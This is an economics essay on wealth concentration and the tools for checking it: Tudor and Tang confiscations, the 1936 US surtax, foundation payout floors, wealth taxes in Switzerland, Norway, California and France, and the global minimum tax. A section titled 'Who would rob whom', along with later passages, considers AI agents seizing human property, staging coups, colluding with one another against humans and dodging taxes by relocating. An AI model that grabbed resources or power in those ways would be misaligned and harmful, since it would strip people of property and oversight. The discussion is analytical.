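Monastic wealth was easy to find and hard to move. Henry VIII's surveyors could list every manor, and nobody could take the land abroad. In China, bronze Buddhas stood on public display and could be melted down for their copper. Gernet thinks governments carried out the great suppressions of Buddhism there mainly to get metal for coins. In 955 the government gave people fifty days to sell it their copper statues and utensils, and threatened death for any household that failed to supply five pounds.

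Monks also had few armed allies. A lord could raise troops in proportion to his land, and one whose land was all in one place might challenge the king, so William the Conqueror scattered his followers' estates across England. Monasteries posed no such threat, and no heir expected to inherit from them. A pension satisfied many of those who lost the most.

Rulers usually acted when they were short of money. Henry needed to pay for his war. *Buddhism in Late Tang* connects China's suppression of Buddhism in 845 with a severe shortage of copper and with the temples' exemption from tax, which made them rich while the state's revenue fell. Temples also sheltered taxpayers. Gernet thinks many of the 700,000 monks and nuns recorded in 830 were farmers who had bought ordination certificates to avoid tax and forced labour.

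Both rulers had religious as well as financial motives. Henry was breaking with the Pope, and Wuzong was a committed Taoist. In his decree, translated in *Clash and Collapse*, Wuzong complained that Buddhism wasted labour and wealth on temples, but also that it divided subjects from their emperor and children from their parents. The quarrel with the Pope helps to explain how complete Henry's seizure was, but English governments had been taking monastic property long before the Reformation. They dissolved priories that depended on French monasteries during the Hundred Years' War, and in the 1520s Cardinal Wolsey closed about twenty houses to fund a college and a school.

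### Wealth that buys protection

Large fortunes can also make their owners safer. Chinese emperors tried to limit the number of temples, but Gernet says the imperial relatives and high officials who founded many of them were often too influential to control. These patrons also lobbied for official status for their temples, which brought privileges and some safety, since governments closed unofficial temples first.

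English landowners used influence in the same way. Heldring and colleagues find that the gentry were more likely to live where monasteries had owned land. They also find that the gentry's connections in Parliament helped them enclose common land, turning shared fields and pasture into private property. They became richer partly through laws that their wealth helped them obtain.

Suppose the 4% reinvestor spends a tenth of his income on lawyers, guards and friends at court, and this reduces seizures from one every 50 years to one every 200. His wealth then grows at 3.6% − 0.35%, or about 3.25%, and he overtakes the rival who pays out a quarter.

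But protection can fail when the people an owner relies on gain from his fall. The English monasteries employed bailiffs to collect their rents and stewards to represent them in public life. When the Crown sold the monasteries' land, these men were often among the buyers.

### Who would rob whom

Human owners might one day depend on AI agents as monks depended on their stewards. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI could help lock in a more stable world, where wealth passes to descendants. In his reply, thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who points out that property has not historically survived changes of this size. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on human law for protection against a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

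Thezvi thinks AIs might agree to take human property while respecting one another's, and says this has often happened to groups that held much of the wealth but little power. Henry VIII did something similar when he took the monasteries' land but not the great landowners' estates. Jan Kulveit adds that if machines do the fighting as well as the work, humans could no longer back their claims with threats and would also lose control of the state.

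Some people propose giving AIs property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system. That might make AIs less willing to weaken it, but thezvi warns that it would also let them become the largest owners.

Whether insecure property weakens the claim depends on who takes the wealth. If voters remain in charge, he expects them to redistribute wealth on a huge scale, and perhaps to confiscate the most extreme fortunes, which would limit selection for reinvestment. But if AIs with large holdings take from humans who live off their capital, selection speeds up.

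Bostrom expects the more productive agents to do most of the seizing. They might stage a coup, make many small raids or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Agents who spend time on art and friendship could rob them in return, but he expects these less productive agents to lose more than they gain. In the model, the seizure term would then reduce the spender's growth. If the rival who pays out a quarter lost half his wealth every 50 years, his growth would drop from 3% to 1.6%, and the reinvestor's lead would widen from 1 point to 2.4.

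The monasteries show that productivity alone does not settle such a contest. They drove harder bargains with tenants than other landlords did. Rents were fixed forever in 13% of 2,136 monastic tenancies, compared with about a third of land in England as a whole. The monasteries still lost everything to a king who could command Parliament. Bostrom's prediction therefore holds only if productive agents can turn their output into force or political influence, which is more plausible for an AI agent that can build its own guards than it was for monks.

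Bostrom doubts that a war over resources would simply pit the productive against the playful, since coalitions might recruit from both. If advanced minds could prove that they had permanently bound themselves to an alliance, some of the less productive might join the winning side early and be safe forever. He would rather avoid the war by creating a *singleton*, a world order with a single highest decision-maker, which could enforce property rights and regulate competition. But even secure property rights would protect only what people already own, and the more productive agents could still claim most of the unowned resources in space.

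Faster growth would leave rulers less time to act against a large owner while it is still weak. A pure reinvestor earning 50% a year takes nine years to become a hundred times as rich, while one earning 4% takes 115 years, which gives several successive rulers time to notice.

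## Taxes on retained profits and minimum payout rules

A government can slow a reinvestor's growth year by year by taxing the profit that a firm keeps or by requiring a fund to pay out a minimum amount. These measures are more gradual than outright confiscation, such as Henry VIII's seizure of the monasteries' land. The United States has used both retained-profit taxes and payout rules, although other parts of its tax code reward owners for leaving profits in the firm.

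### The surtax of 1936

In March 1936 Franklin Roosevelt needed $620 million a year in new revenue. The Supreme Court had struck down a tax that paid for farm support, and Congress had voted to pay veterans a bonus nine years early. In his *Supplemental Budget Message to Congress* (Roosevelt, 1936), he suggested taxing the profits that corporations did not distribute.

Rich people paid high income tax on dividends but none on profits that a company kept, so those who didn't need the money yet left it there. The Treasury expected corporations to retain more than $4.5 billion in profits in 1936, which would cost the government over $1.3 billion in tax. Roosevelt also thought the practice unfair to small shareholders. In an example he gave reporters, which appears in Time's *Taxation*, two rich men own 51% of a company and decide to pay no dividends, although the other shareholders may need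 the money.

Some of his advisers had a larger aim. Rexford Tugwell, an economist, believed that retained earnings had let managers build too many factories in the 1920s and so helped to cause the Depression. He wanted firms to pay out their profits and ask investors to fund new factories, the same discipline that Easterbrook later saw in dividends. *The Proposed Tax on Undistributed Earnings* (May 1936), an unsigned memorandum, blamed retention for "uneconomic bigness" and for the absorption of small firms by large ones. It proposed to exempt small companies and to set rates so high that large ones would no longer gain by keeping profits. Large companies that wanted to expand could sell new shares.

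Roosevelt had hoped to replace the existing taxes on corporate income with a tax of about 35% on undistributed earnings, according to Time. Congress kept the corporate income tax and added a milder surtax, with rates that rose with the share of profit a firm kept:

| Part of the year's profit that the firm kept | Surtax rate |
|---|---|
| First 10% | 7% |
| From 10% to 20% | 12% |
| From 20% to 40% | 17% |
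| From 40% to 60% | 22% |
| Above 60% | 27% |

(Profit here means roughly what remained after the ordinary corporate income tax.)

A firm that kept all its profit owed 20.5% of it in tax and had 79.5% left to reinvest. A firm that paid out a fifth owed 15.1% and had 64.9% left. The surtax narrowed the gap between the shares of profit they could reinvest from 20 percentage points to 14.6. If both earned 5%, the gap between their growth rates fell from 1 percentage point to 0.73, so the surtax slowed selection among firms but came nowhere near stopping it.

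The tax was also too low to persuade the richest owners to pay out profits. According to the memorandum, people with incomes above $74,000 paid personal surtax rates of 47% to 75%, while the highest rate then under discussion for companies was 45%. The final rate of 27% widened the gap. If a company kept another $100, at least $73 stayed in the business. If it paid the $100 to a controlling shareholder with an income that high, he had at most $53 left.

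### Firms that paid the surtax

American corporations paid much larger dividends in 1936 than in 1935, though profits were also recovering. Some firms kept their earnings and paid the surtax instead. In *Internal Finance and Investment* (working paper 1993, revised and published 1995), Charles Calomiris and Glenn Hubbard used this choice to identify which firms had trouble raising money.

Economists had long suspected that firms without easy access to outside money invest less than they should. This is hard to test because a firm with plenty of cash usually has good prospects too, and either could explain its investment. Researchers also rarely know what outside money would cost a particular firm. Calomiris and Hubbard used the surtax to estimate that cost from data on individual firms.

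Suppose a firm owes a 22% surtax on its next dollar of retained profit. If it keeps the dollar, it has 78 cents to invest. It could instead pay out the dollar, owe no surtax on it, and raise the same 78 cents by selling new shares. A firm that keeps the dollar must think that raising 78 cents from outsiders would cost its owners more than a dollar, a premium of at least 28%. The same reasoning gives a premium of about 8% for a firm that stops at the 7% rate and 37% for one that keeps retaining profits at the 27% rate.

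Calomiris and Hubbard then compared investment by firms with high and low surtax rates, allowing for differences in their investment opportunities. The firms that paid high rates tended to be small and growing, and their investment depended on how much cash they generated. Cash made little difference to investment by the other firms.

One weakness of the method is that a firm that kept its profits to spare a rich controlling shareholder personal tax would look short of outside finance even if banks were eager to lend to it. Tax avoidance explains the link between cash and investment less well, since a firm that retained profits only for tax reasons would not need to cut investment when cash ran low.

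If Calomiris and Hubbard are right, the surtax did the most harm to firms its supporters did not want to hurt. A large, well-known company could pay out its profits and sell new shares at little cost. A small company with a promising project but no reputation among investors had to retain its profits and pay the surtax, or give up the project. A tax meant to restrain big business therefore helped established firms stay ahead of new ones. Part of this problem was foreseen in the memorandum, which included a request to exempt small companies.

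The surtax did even less to stop selection among owners. A pure reinvestor with shares in many companies could collect larger dividends, pay income tax on them and spend all the rest on more shares, so he lost only the tax. For AI agents, the effect would depend on whether investors trusted them. An agent that could prove it would use money well could pay out its profits every year and immediately raise the same amount again, while one that could not would be in the same position as the small manufacturer.

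Christie and Nanda (1994), in *Free Cash Flow, Shareholder Value, and the Undistributed Profits Tax*, found that share prices rose when the government announced the surtax, especially at companies that paid low dividends. They concluded that shareholders had wanted larger dividends than managers were willing to pay. Calomiris and Hubbard dispute this interpretation. Roosevelt's message also proposed abolishing the corporate income tax, which could have raised share prices by itself. But that does not clearly explain why prices rose most at low-dividend companies, which had the most to lose from the new tax.

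Business leaders hated the surtax, and many blamed it when the economy fell back into recession in 1937. But the government had also begun collecting Social Security taxes and stopped paying the veterans' bonus, and the Federal Reserve had tightened credit, so the recession is poor evidence of the surtax's own effect. Congress reduced the surtax to a penalty of at most 2.5% in 1938 and let it lapse after 1939.

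### What a business reasonably needs

The accumulated earnings tax, an older and narrower penalty that is still in force, applies to companies that keep profits so that their shareholders can avoid personal tax. It goes back to the income tax law of 1913. The tax is now 20% of the profit a company improperly adds to its reserves in a year, on top of ordinary corporate income tax. Most companies can accumulate $250,000 in total before they have to justify keeping more.

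Beyond that amount, a company can keep profits without owing the tax if they serve the reasonable needs of the business, including future needs for which it has specific and feasible plans. A manufacturer with $50 million in the bank and a detailed plan for a $60 million factory should owe nothing. A family company that holds $50 million in bonds and has no plans for it may owe $200,000 on the next million it keeps. If a company's reserves exceed its needs, the law presumes that it meant to avoid tax unless it proves otherwise.

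Large firms seldom have to pay the tax. They can usually justify their reserves by citing a factory, an acquisition, a debt or a possible downturn, and judges are reluctant to tell managers how much money a business needs. Since 1984 the law has clearly covered companies with many shareholders, but it is hard to argue that a listed company hoards cash to reduce its owners' taxes when those owners include pension funds that pay none. Berkshire Hathaway held more than $300 billion in cash and Treasury bills in 2025, and could say it needed the money for acquisitions and insurance claims.

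The accumulated earnings tax also doesn't apply to a pure reinvestor, who puts every dollar of profit into new machines and can show a business need for all of it. It falls on owners who let money sit idle, like the satiated owners on Imas's island, so it gives a company one more reason to expand.

### Five per cent of assets

Private foundations face a stricter rule. In the 1960s many members of Congress suspected that rich families were taking tax deductions for gifts to foundations that passed little on to charity. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 required a foundation to pay out all its net income or a set percentage of its assets, whichever was greater. The percentage began at 6% and varied with market returns until Congress fixed it at 5% in 1976. In 1981 Congress dropped the income requirement and kept only the 5% minimum.

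Inflation was the main argument for dropping it. Suppose bonds yield 14% while prices rise by 10%. A foundation that owns bonds and pays out all the interest loses about 9% of its purchasing power in a year. If it pays out 5% of its assets instead, it loses about 1%.

The 5% rule is fairly strict as long as returns are ordinary, but it weakens as they rise. The growth of a fund that pays out only the minimum is:

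growth rate = rate of return − 5%

The table compares this with a rule that takes half of all income:

| Return | Share of income that the 5% rule takes | Growth under the 5% rule | Growth if the fund must pay out half its income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 45% | 25% |

A foundation that must pay out 5% of its assets each year stops growing if it earns 5%, but if it earns 50%, it still reinvests nine tenths of its income and doubles in less than two years. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5% under full automation, and say the minimum would then be "close to meaningless" unless somebody raised it. Raising it in line with returns would be risky because returns can fall. A foundation that had to pay out 50% of its assets would lose almost half its wealth in the first year that it earned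 only 5%.

A payout floor set as a share of income adjusts automatically to a foundation's returns only if the law defines income broadly. The test that Congress dropped in 1981 counted interest and dividends but left out long-term capital gains. Suppose a foundation owns $100 million of shares that rise by $45 million and pay $5 million in dividends. It has earned 50%, but even if it had to pay out all its interest and dividends, it would pay out only $5 million, the same as under the rule based on assets. To restrain a fund that owns fast-growing companies, the rule would have to count gains before the foundation sells its shares. The foundation might then have to sell shares in a private company that nobody can value with confidence.

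Foundations can also easily satisfy the present rule without giving much away. Reasonable administrative costs count towards the 5%, and so do many grants to donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends gifts to charity. These accounts have no minimum payout, so a foundation can meet its quota by moving money from one reserve to another.

Universities have no payout rule, but the richest private ones pay tax on their investment income. Congress introduced the tax in 2017 at a flat 1.4%. A law that Donald Trump signed in July 2025 raised it, from the 2026 tax year, to as much as 8%, depending on the size of the endowment per student:

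| Endowment per student | Tax on net investment income |
|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% |
| $750,000 to $2 million | 4% |
| Above $2 million | 8% |

Colleges with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students are exempt.

Because this is a tax on income, the reduction in growth is proportional to returns. If an endowment earns 10% and spends 5% of its assets, a tax of 8% on all its returns lowers its growth from 5% to 4.2%. If it earns 50% and spends the same share, its growth falls from 45% to 41%, which is still faster than most other owners' wealth will grow. The actual reductions are smaller, since universities owe the tax on gains only when they sell.

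### Requiring people to spend

Trammell and Patel suggest extending the minimum payout rule for foundations to individuals. Each person would have to spend some minimum share of their wealth or income, either every year or over a lifetime. The government could enforce the lifetime version by capping inheritances. Nobody's wealth could then outgrow everyone else's simply because they saved more.

Suppose the law requires everyone to spend at least a fifth of their income, including gains on assets they have not sold. An owner who earns 50% and would have reinvested all of it now grows at 40%, as fast as an owner with the same return who already spent a fifth. The rule closes the gap in growth at any rate of return, as long as both owners earn the same rate. If the larger owner earns 60% instead, he grows at 48% and still pulls ahead, because the rule equalizes only the share of income they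 save.

Trammell and Patel call the spending rule ham-fisted. If the state confiscates whatever a person was required to spend but did not, the rule amounts to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. It is simple, though, and politicians need not describe it as a tax. Trammell and Patel also warn that people would try to meet the requirement with spending that is really investment, such as research.

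This last problem seems to me the most serious, and research is only one example of it.

A collector who spends $10 million on a painting still owns something worth $10 million. An owner who is required to spend but has no interest in pleasures will look for outlays that strengthen his position, such as advertising, lobbying or gifts to useful allies. If these raise his return enough, the spending requirement makes his wealth grow faster.

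Enforcement would be harder still for AI agents. A limit on inheritances would not affect an agent that never dies, and an agent's consumption is difficult to distinguish from its investment. A human's food and holidays are clearly consumption, but an agent that buys computing time may be using it to run itself, improve itself, serve customers, or do all three at once.

Trammell and Patel argue that when machines can build more machines, the economy's growth rate depends on how much people save, so taxes that discourage saving slow growth permanently. A spending requirement would do the same by forbidding saving above a certain level, a drawback it would not have today. Trammell and Patel still consider taxes on capital worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

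The state might also need the opposite rule, a maximum rate of spending, to stop the poorest owners from spending too much while a minimum rate stops the richest from spending too little.

### Tax rules that favour keeping profits

Most of the American tax code instead favors retaining profits. The "leak" that Roosevelt complained about still exists, because companies pay 21% on their profits while the top personal income tax rate is 37%. If a rich person earns $100 of interest directly, she may have $63 left to reinvest. If her company earns it, the company has $79 left, and she owes nothing more until she takes the money out. The accumulated earnings tax and the similar personal holding company tax exist largely to stop people from exploiting this difference.

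Owners also pay no tax on a rise in the value of their shares until they sell. Suppose two companies each earn 8% a year after corporate tax, and their shareholders pay 20% on both dividends and gains. One company pays out all its profit, and its shareholder reinvests what remains after tax, so her wealth grows at 6.4% a year. The other keeps all its profit, so its shareholder's wealth grows at 8% until he sells:

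| | $100 after 30 years |
|---|---|
| Dividends taxed every year, then reinvested | $643 |
| Profits kept in the firm, shares sold and taxed at the end | $825 |
| Profits kept in the firm, owner dies without selling | $1,006 |

The last row depends on how assets are taxed at death. An heir who sells inherited shares pays tax only on the rise in their value since the previous owner died, so nobody pays income tax on the earlier gain. The estate tax may still apply, but in 2026 it exempts the first $15 million a person leaves.

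Tax deferral matters sooner when returns are high. At a 50% return, a shareholder whose company retains its profits has twice as much after ten years as one who receives dividends, if neither has sold any shares. At an 8% return, the first shareholder has only 56% more after thirty years.

These rules favour firms that retain their profits, but they do not require their owners to be frugal. A shareholder can borrow against his shares, spend the loan and leave his heirs to repay it after his death. This lets him consume a lot without selling shares, while the company keeps reinvesting all its profit. But the debt and its interest reduce his wealth, so he still falls behind a shareholder who borrows nothing.

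Since 2023 listed companies have also paid a 1% excise on the shares they buy back, minus the value of any new shares they issue. Unlike the 1936 surtax, which taxed retained profits, the excise taxes money returned to shareholders. A company that spends $100 million on buybacks and issues no new shares owes $1 million, but it would owe no excise if it built a data centre instead. The tax is too small to change many investment decisions, and it also makes dividends slightly more attractive relative to buybacks.

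## Wealth taxes and the movement of capital across borders

A wealth tax takes a percentage of everything an owner holds, usually every year, whether or not the holdings earned anything. A tax on retained profits or a payout floor for foundations misses a reinvestor who owns shares in many companies and never sells them. A wealth tax reaches him, but it does not always slow the growth of his wealth relative to a spender's.

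Suppose a pure reinvestor and an owner who reinvests 80% earn the same return, and the state takes 2% of wealth a year. The table gives their growth rates, with the reinvestor's first:

| Who pays the tax | Return of 5% | Return of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% and 4% | 50% and 40% |
| Both, and the spender consumes as much as before | 3% and 2% | 48% and 38% |
| Both, and the spender consumes a fifth of his after-tax income | 3% and 2.4% | 48% and 38.4% |
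| Only the reinvestor, because his fortune is larger | 3% and 4% | 48% and 40% |

If the spender doesn't change his spending habits, a tax on both owners doesn't change the growth gap. If he cuts his consumption to fit his lower income, that cut alone narrows the gap to 0.6 percentage points at a 5% return. A tax on only the larger fortune reverses which fortune grows faster only if the tax rate is higher than the original growth gap.

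Most wealth taxes apply only to the part of a fortune above a threshold, which lets them cap how far a reinvestor gets ahead of a spender. If the threshold rises by 4% a year, in step with the spender's wealth, a reinvestor who earns 5% and has twice the threshold pays a 2% tax on half of his fortune, or 1% of the whole. His fortune then also grows at 4%, and he gets no further ahead. If the return were 50% and the threshold rose by 40% a year, the tax rate would have to be 20% to keep him at twice the threshold. A threshold fixed in dollars would not limit his lead in the long run, because the spender would eventually pass it too. Once both fortunes are far above it, both owners pay about 2% of their wealth, and the original gap between their growth rates returns.

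### Declared wealth and real wealth

Switzerland is a good place to study how people respond to wealth taxes, because each canton sets its own. Marius Brülhart, Jonathan Gruber, Matthias Krapf and Kurt Schmidheiny compared cantons that had changed their rates by different amounts. In 2022 they reported that a cut of one percentage point raised declared wealth by at least 43% after six years. Saving cannot explain much of that, because an owner who saved the whole tax cut would be only about 6% richer by then. Using tax records from two cantons, the researchers attributed 24% of the effect to people moving and 21% to higher house prices. Much of the rest was probably wealth that people had been hiding, since Swiss banks do not report their clients' holdings to the tax authorities. Owners pay no tax on wealth they hide, and it goes on compounding, so a badly enforced tax favours those who are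 good at concealment.

Denmark gives better evidence on real accumulation. It taxed wealth at up to 2.2% a year until the late 1980s, then cut the rate to 1% and abolished the tax in 1997. Katrine Jakobsen, Kristian Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and Gabriel Zucman (2020) compared couples, whose tax-free allowance had doubled, with single people, whose allowance had not. Among the very rich, they compared households that gained from the rate cut with households whose total tax was already capped. Wealth rose more in the households whose tax had fallen, and the effect was larger among the very rich.

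In 2010 Norway adopted a formula for valuing houses that gave similar homes on either side of a boundary different taxable values. Marius Ring found that households with higher valuations, and therefore a heavier wealth tax, saved more, and that they funded the extra saving mainly by earning more. People saving towards a fixed sum would behave this way. But these were mostly well-off people with jobs, and a pure reinvestor could not respond as they did because he already saves everything.

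Emigration seems to depend on how far people must go. In Switzerland, where people only had to change cantons, moves raised declared wealth by about 10% for each percentage point cut from the tax rate. For Denmark and Sweden, Kleven and colleagues estimated in 2024 that an extra percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run. Norway's experience looks less reassuring. After Norway raised its top rate to 1.1% in 2022, the newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* counted more than 30 very rich people leaving in a year, more than in the previous 13 years combined. Few people left, but they included Kjell Inge Røkke, one of the richest men in the country. Norway has since tightened its exit tax, which applies to the unrealized gains of people who leave.

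### California's billionaires

Billionaires can move from California to Nevada without a visa, which makes the state more like a Swiss canton than a Scandinavian country. In November 2026, Californians voted on a wealth tax for the state's roughly 250 billionaires. According to the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 40*, the official voter guide, anyone who lived in the state on 1 January 2026 and had a net worth above $1 billion would have owed a one-time tax of 5% of their net worth. The measure excluded real estate and most pensions, and taxpayers could have spread the payment over five years for an extra charge. Ninety percent of the revenue would have gone to health care.

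According to the California Budget & Policy Center, the rate rose gradually between $1 billion and $1.1 billion. Someone with $1.05 billion would have owed 2.5%, or about $26 million. Going from $1 billion to $1.1 billion in wealth would have added $55 million to the bill. Above $1.1 billion, the rate was the same for everyone, so the tax would not have slowed the richest billionaires relative to the others.

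A single payment of 5% also does little to weaken selection. The reinvestor in the example would make up the loss in about a year at a 5% return, and in less than seven weeks at 50%. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) describes the tax as small relative to recent gains. The total wealth of the state's billionaires grew by 144% between 2023 and 2025, and a fortune growing at that pace would recover from the tax in about six weeks.

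The argument in California was mostly about how much revenue the tax would raise. Boll and colleagues expected about $100 billion (Emmanuel Saez gave unpaid advice on the measure's design). A Stanford study described by CBS News estimated only $30 billion, because billionaires who had already left, including the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had taken about $540 billion with them. The state's Legislative Analyst predicted that the tax would raise tens of billions and reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year.

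Fortune (2026) reports that California's billionaires paid $4.1 billion in income tax the year before. Even if all of them left for good, the lost income tax would take 25 years to match $100 billion in wealth tax revenue, or about seven years if the tax raised only $30 billion. Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* makes a stronger argument against the tax, pointing out that a state that has taxed wealth once cannot credibly promise not to do it again. A billionaire deciding whether to stay would therefore consider any later taxes as well as the first 5%.

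Voters rejected the measure by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Very rich opponents had given $378.4 million to defeat it, including $102 million from Brin, while its supporters raised $33.5 million. The opponents' spending came to only about 0.4% of the $100 billion the tax was supposed to raise. The spending may not have decided the result, since the Democratic governor and the teachers' union also opposed the tax. The union behind the measure had offered to cut the rate to 2%, but the governor's office still considered the measure flawed.

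WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins* reports that voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets. Only another popular vote can undo it. The measure also bans retroactive taxes, so a future wealth tax could not reach back to people who lived in the state before it passed, and billionaires would have time to leave.

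### A minimum tax in France

In France, Zucman suggested that about 1,800 households with more than €100 million should pay at least 2% of their net wealth in tax each year, with the taxes they already pay counting toward that minimum. Supporters expect this to raise €15–25 billion a year, according to Boursorama's *Budget : la taxe Zucman enflamme les débats à l'Assemblée* (2026), though others dispute the figure. Unlike the wealth tax that France abolished in 2018, the tax would fully cover the shares that owners hold in their own companies.

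Because taxes already paid count towards the minimum tax, it falls hardest on owners who keep their profits inside a company. Suppose two owners each earn 5% a year on their wealth, and the only other tax is 30% of whatever they take out of their companies. The spender consumes 1% of his wealth, so he takes out 1.43%, pays 0.43% in tax, and his wealth grows at 3.57%. The reinvestor takes out nothing and pays no tax, so his wealth grows at 5%. Under a 2% minimum, each pays 2% of his wealth in total, and the growth rates fall to 2% and 3%. The gap shrinks from 1.43 points to 1 because the reinvestor no longer benefits from deferring tax. The remaining gap comes from the spender's consumption, which the minimum doesn't offset.

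The National Assembly approved the tax in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it in June by 188 votes to 129, as China Daily (2025) reported. In October the Assembly rejected it too, by 228 to 172, according to The Express Tribune's *French lawmakers reject wealth tax as budget tensions mount* (2025). It also rejected a lighter version that exempted innovative and family-owned companies. The final 2026 budget instead taxed personal holding companies, but Parliament had weakened that tax so much that its expected yield fell from €1 billion to €100 million, according to Linternaute's *Budget de l'Etat 2026 : de nouveaux impôts* (2026).

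The Assembly rejected Zucman's tax again in October 2026, after the budget's chief rapporteur had warned that the largest fortunes might leave. Deputies voted to tighten the exit tax, however. Entrevue's *Exit tax durcie* reports that emigrants would have had to keep their shares for fifteen years, instead of the current two to five, to escape tax on their gains. Atlantico's *France 2027 : budget introuvable, la taxe Zucman pour nous achever* (2026) reports that the amendment lapsed in November, when the Assembly rejected the entire revenue half of the budget by 458 votes to none and the original text went to the Senate.

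### Why tax capital and not consumption

Trammell and Patel want a far more ambitious tax that applies worldwide, with rates that rise steeply with the size of the fortune. They concede that a progressive tax on consumption would have roughly the same effect, since people eventually consume what they invest. But if governments cannot commit to keeping the rate up, rich people may wait to consume until a year when it is low. And only a tax that redistributes capital would spread what they call "real power" (control of the machines).

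Their first reason is weaker here because the claim about reinvestment concerns owners who may never consume. A consumption tax, however steep, collects nothing from an owner who reinvests everything. It can discourage that owner only if he plans to spend one day, and an AI agent instructed to enlarge its holdings has no such plan.

A flat tax on consumption, paid back to everyone in equal sums, appeals to economists because it takes the same share of consumption now and later, so it doesn't discourage saving. But Trammell and Patel note that it still lets all capital end up in the same hands. In the example, the spender uses a fifth of his income for consumption, as before. That money now buys less, but his fortune grows at 4% and the reinvestor's at 5%. If these two are the only people in the economy, half of the revenue goes to the reinvestor, who paid none of it. Trammell and Patel say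 a tax can stop concentration only if the value of an owner's future tax bills is a larger share of a larger fortune.

### What the tax costs in growth

Like a spending requirement, a wealth tax can permanently slow growth in an economy where machines build machines. Suppose capital earns 50% a year and its owners reinvest everything, until the state starts taking 10% of their wealth each year and giving it to people who spend it all. Growth falls from 50% to 40%, and after ten years the economy is about half the size it would have been without the tax. If the recipients instead reinvest four fifths of what they receive, growth falls only to 48%, and after ten years the economy is about 13% smaller than it would have been. The slowdown therefore depends at least as much on how the revenue is used as on the tax rate.

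Trammell and Patel also point out that if large investors earn higher returns than small ones, moving capital from large to small lowers the average return, even if the revenue is used carefully. They especially favour heavy taxes on large inheritances, because people care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they can consume themselves. By one estimate they cite, about half of inherited wealth is money that people had not got round to spending before they died. Taxing inheritances should therefore be less of a deterrent to saving than taxing the living.

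### Machines that can go anywhere

Capital already moves more easily than people, and Trammell and Patel think full automation would widen the difference. Owners rarely ship a factory abroad, but they can build the next one there. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and he then reinvests all his returns in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of his capital as the high-tax country after about eight years at a 5% return, or after one year at a 50% return.

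Faster wear has the same effect. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year. If the investor's machines lost value that fast, and he earned 5% after replacing the loss, the high-tax country would have 70% of its original stock after a year and the low-tax country 140%. He would have moved his capital in one year instead of eight, without dismantling anything.

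They give two other reasons. First, machines now need workers, often skilled ones, and most of those live in countries that tax capital, but owners can put robots that need no workers in an empty desert. Second, new technology might let machines operate at sea or in space, where no country has jurisdiction.

Whether moving capital defeats a wealth tax depends on whether the tax is based on where the owner lives or where the assets are. California's measure taxed the owner on his worldwide wealth, so moving a data centre to Texas would have saved him nothing. He would have had to move himself, and most people care where they live. An AI agent that owned property might not care, since it would have no family or friends to keep it in California and could perhaps change its legal residence by copying some files and registering a company. A tax based on the owner's residence would then be as easy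 to avoid as one based on the location of the machines.

A tax based on where machines are located may also fall on the wrong people. Suppose investors can earn 5% anywhere, and one country takes 2% of the value of all machines inside its borders. Owners stop building there until machines become scarce enough to earn 7%, which leaves the owners with the same 5% after tax. The country's workers lose because they have fewer machines to work with, and its landowners lose because fewer firms want sites. The reinvestor still grows at 5% and the spender at 4%, so the tax does not slow selection. Economists have used this reasoning to defend low taxes on capital since at least the 1980s. It weakens if every country charges the tax, because investors then have nowhere to earn the untaxed 5%.

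Land is attractive to tax because it cannot be moved to another country. But if an acre earns $100 a year, nobody will own it once the annual tax exceeds $100. Trammell and Patel therefore think a land tax can raise some revenue but cannot contain inequality while natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

### The global minimum tax

In 2021, more than 130 countries tried to solve the problem for companies by agreeing to a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational groups. The tax applies to groups with revenue of at least €750 million. Bloomberg's *French Lawmakers Push Tax Hikes on Buybacks, 'Superdividends'* (2025) reports that French deputies voted in October 2025 to lower that threshold to €500 million.

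The agreement works even if tax havens don't join. If a group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, governments can collect another $10 million to bring the rate up to 15%. The low-tax country has the first claim. If it declines, the country where the group has its headquarters can collect the money, and if that country also declines, other countries where the group operates can. A haven that keeps its rate at 5% therefore loses revenue to other countries without reducing the group's total tax.

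The global minimum tax proved vulnerable because the United States never adopted it. In 2025 Congress considered punitive taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. That June, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from the charges that foreign governments levy on profits earned outside their borders, and the wider group of countries adopted the exemption in January 2026. American groups still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned within its own borders. They also owe an American minimum tax on foreign profits, but it is based on their average tax rate across all those countries. An American group that pays 30% on $100 million in Germany and nothing on $100 million in a haven has paid 15% overall and may owe no more. A French group in the same position could owe $15 million on its profits in the haven.

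The agreement gives some hope of disciplining small havens, but less of disciplining large powers. Trammell and Patel expect automation to make even small havens hard to discipline. In 2010 the United States broke Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that would not report their American clients. The threat worked because Switzerland was the more dependent of the two countries. Today a small population keeps a haven's real economy small, but a haven full of robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make it easier to detect cheating and to commit to punishing it, though they call this hope tenuous.

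At a 5% return, a flat 15% tax on profits would only narrow the gap between the two owners from 1 percentage point to 0.85.

### Restraint by one power alone

Nick Bostrom described a more general form of the tax haven problem long before the minimum tax existed. A government that wants to protect art, play or friendship from competition could tax the beings who only work and subsidize the others. Bostrom argues that this merely shifts the competition to the level of countries. Unless the policy also makes the country as productive as it can be, countries without such a policy will grow faster, and in the long run the protective country will become marginal or abandon its policy. He concludes that only a singleton, the world order he also proposed as a way to avoid a war over resources, could control the process, because it would have no competitors. A singleton could be a world government,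 a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code, provided that the code included some means of enforcement.

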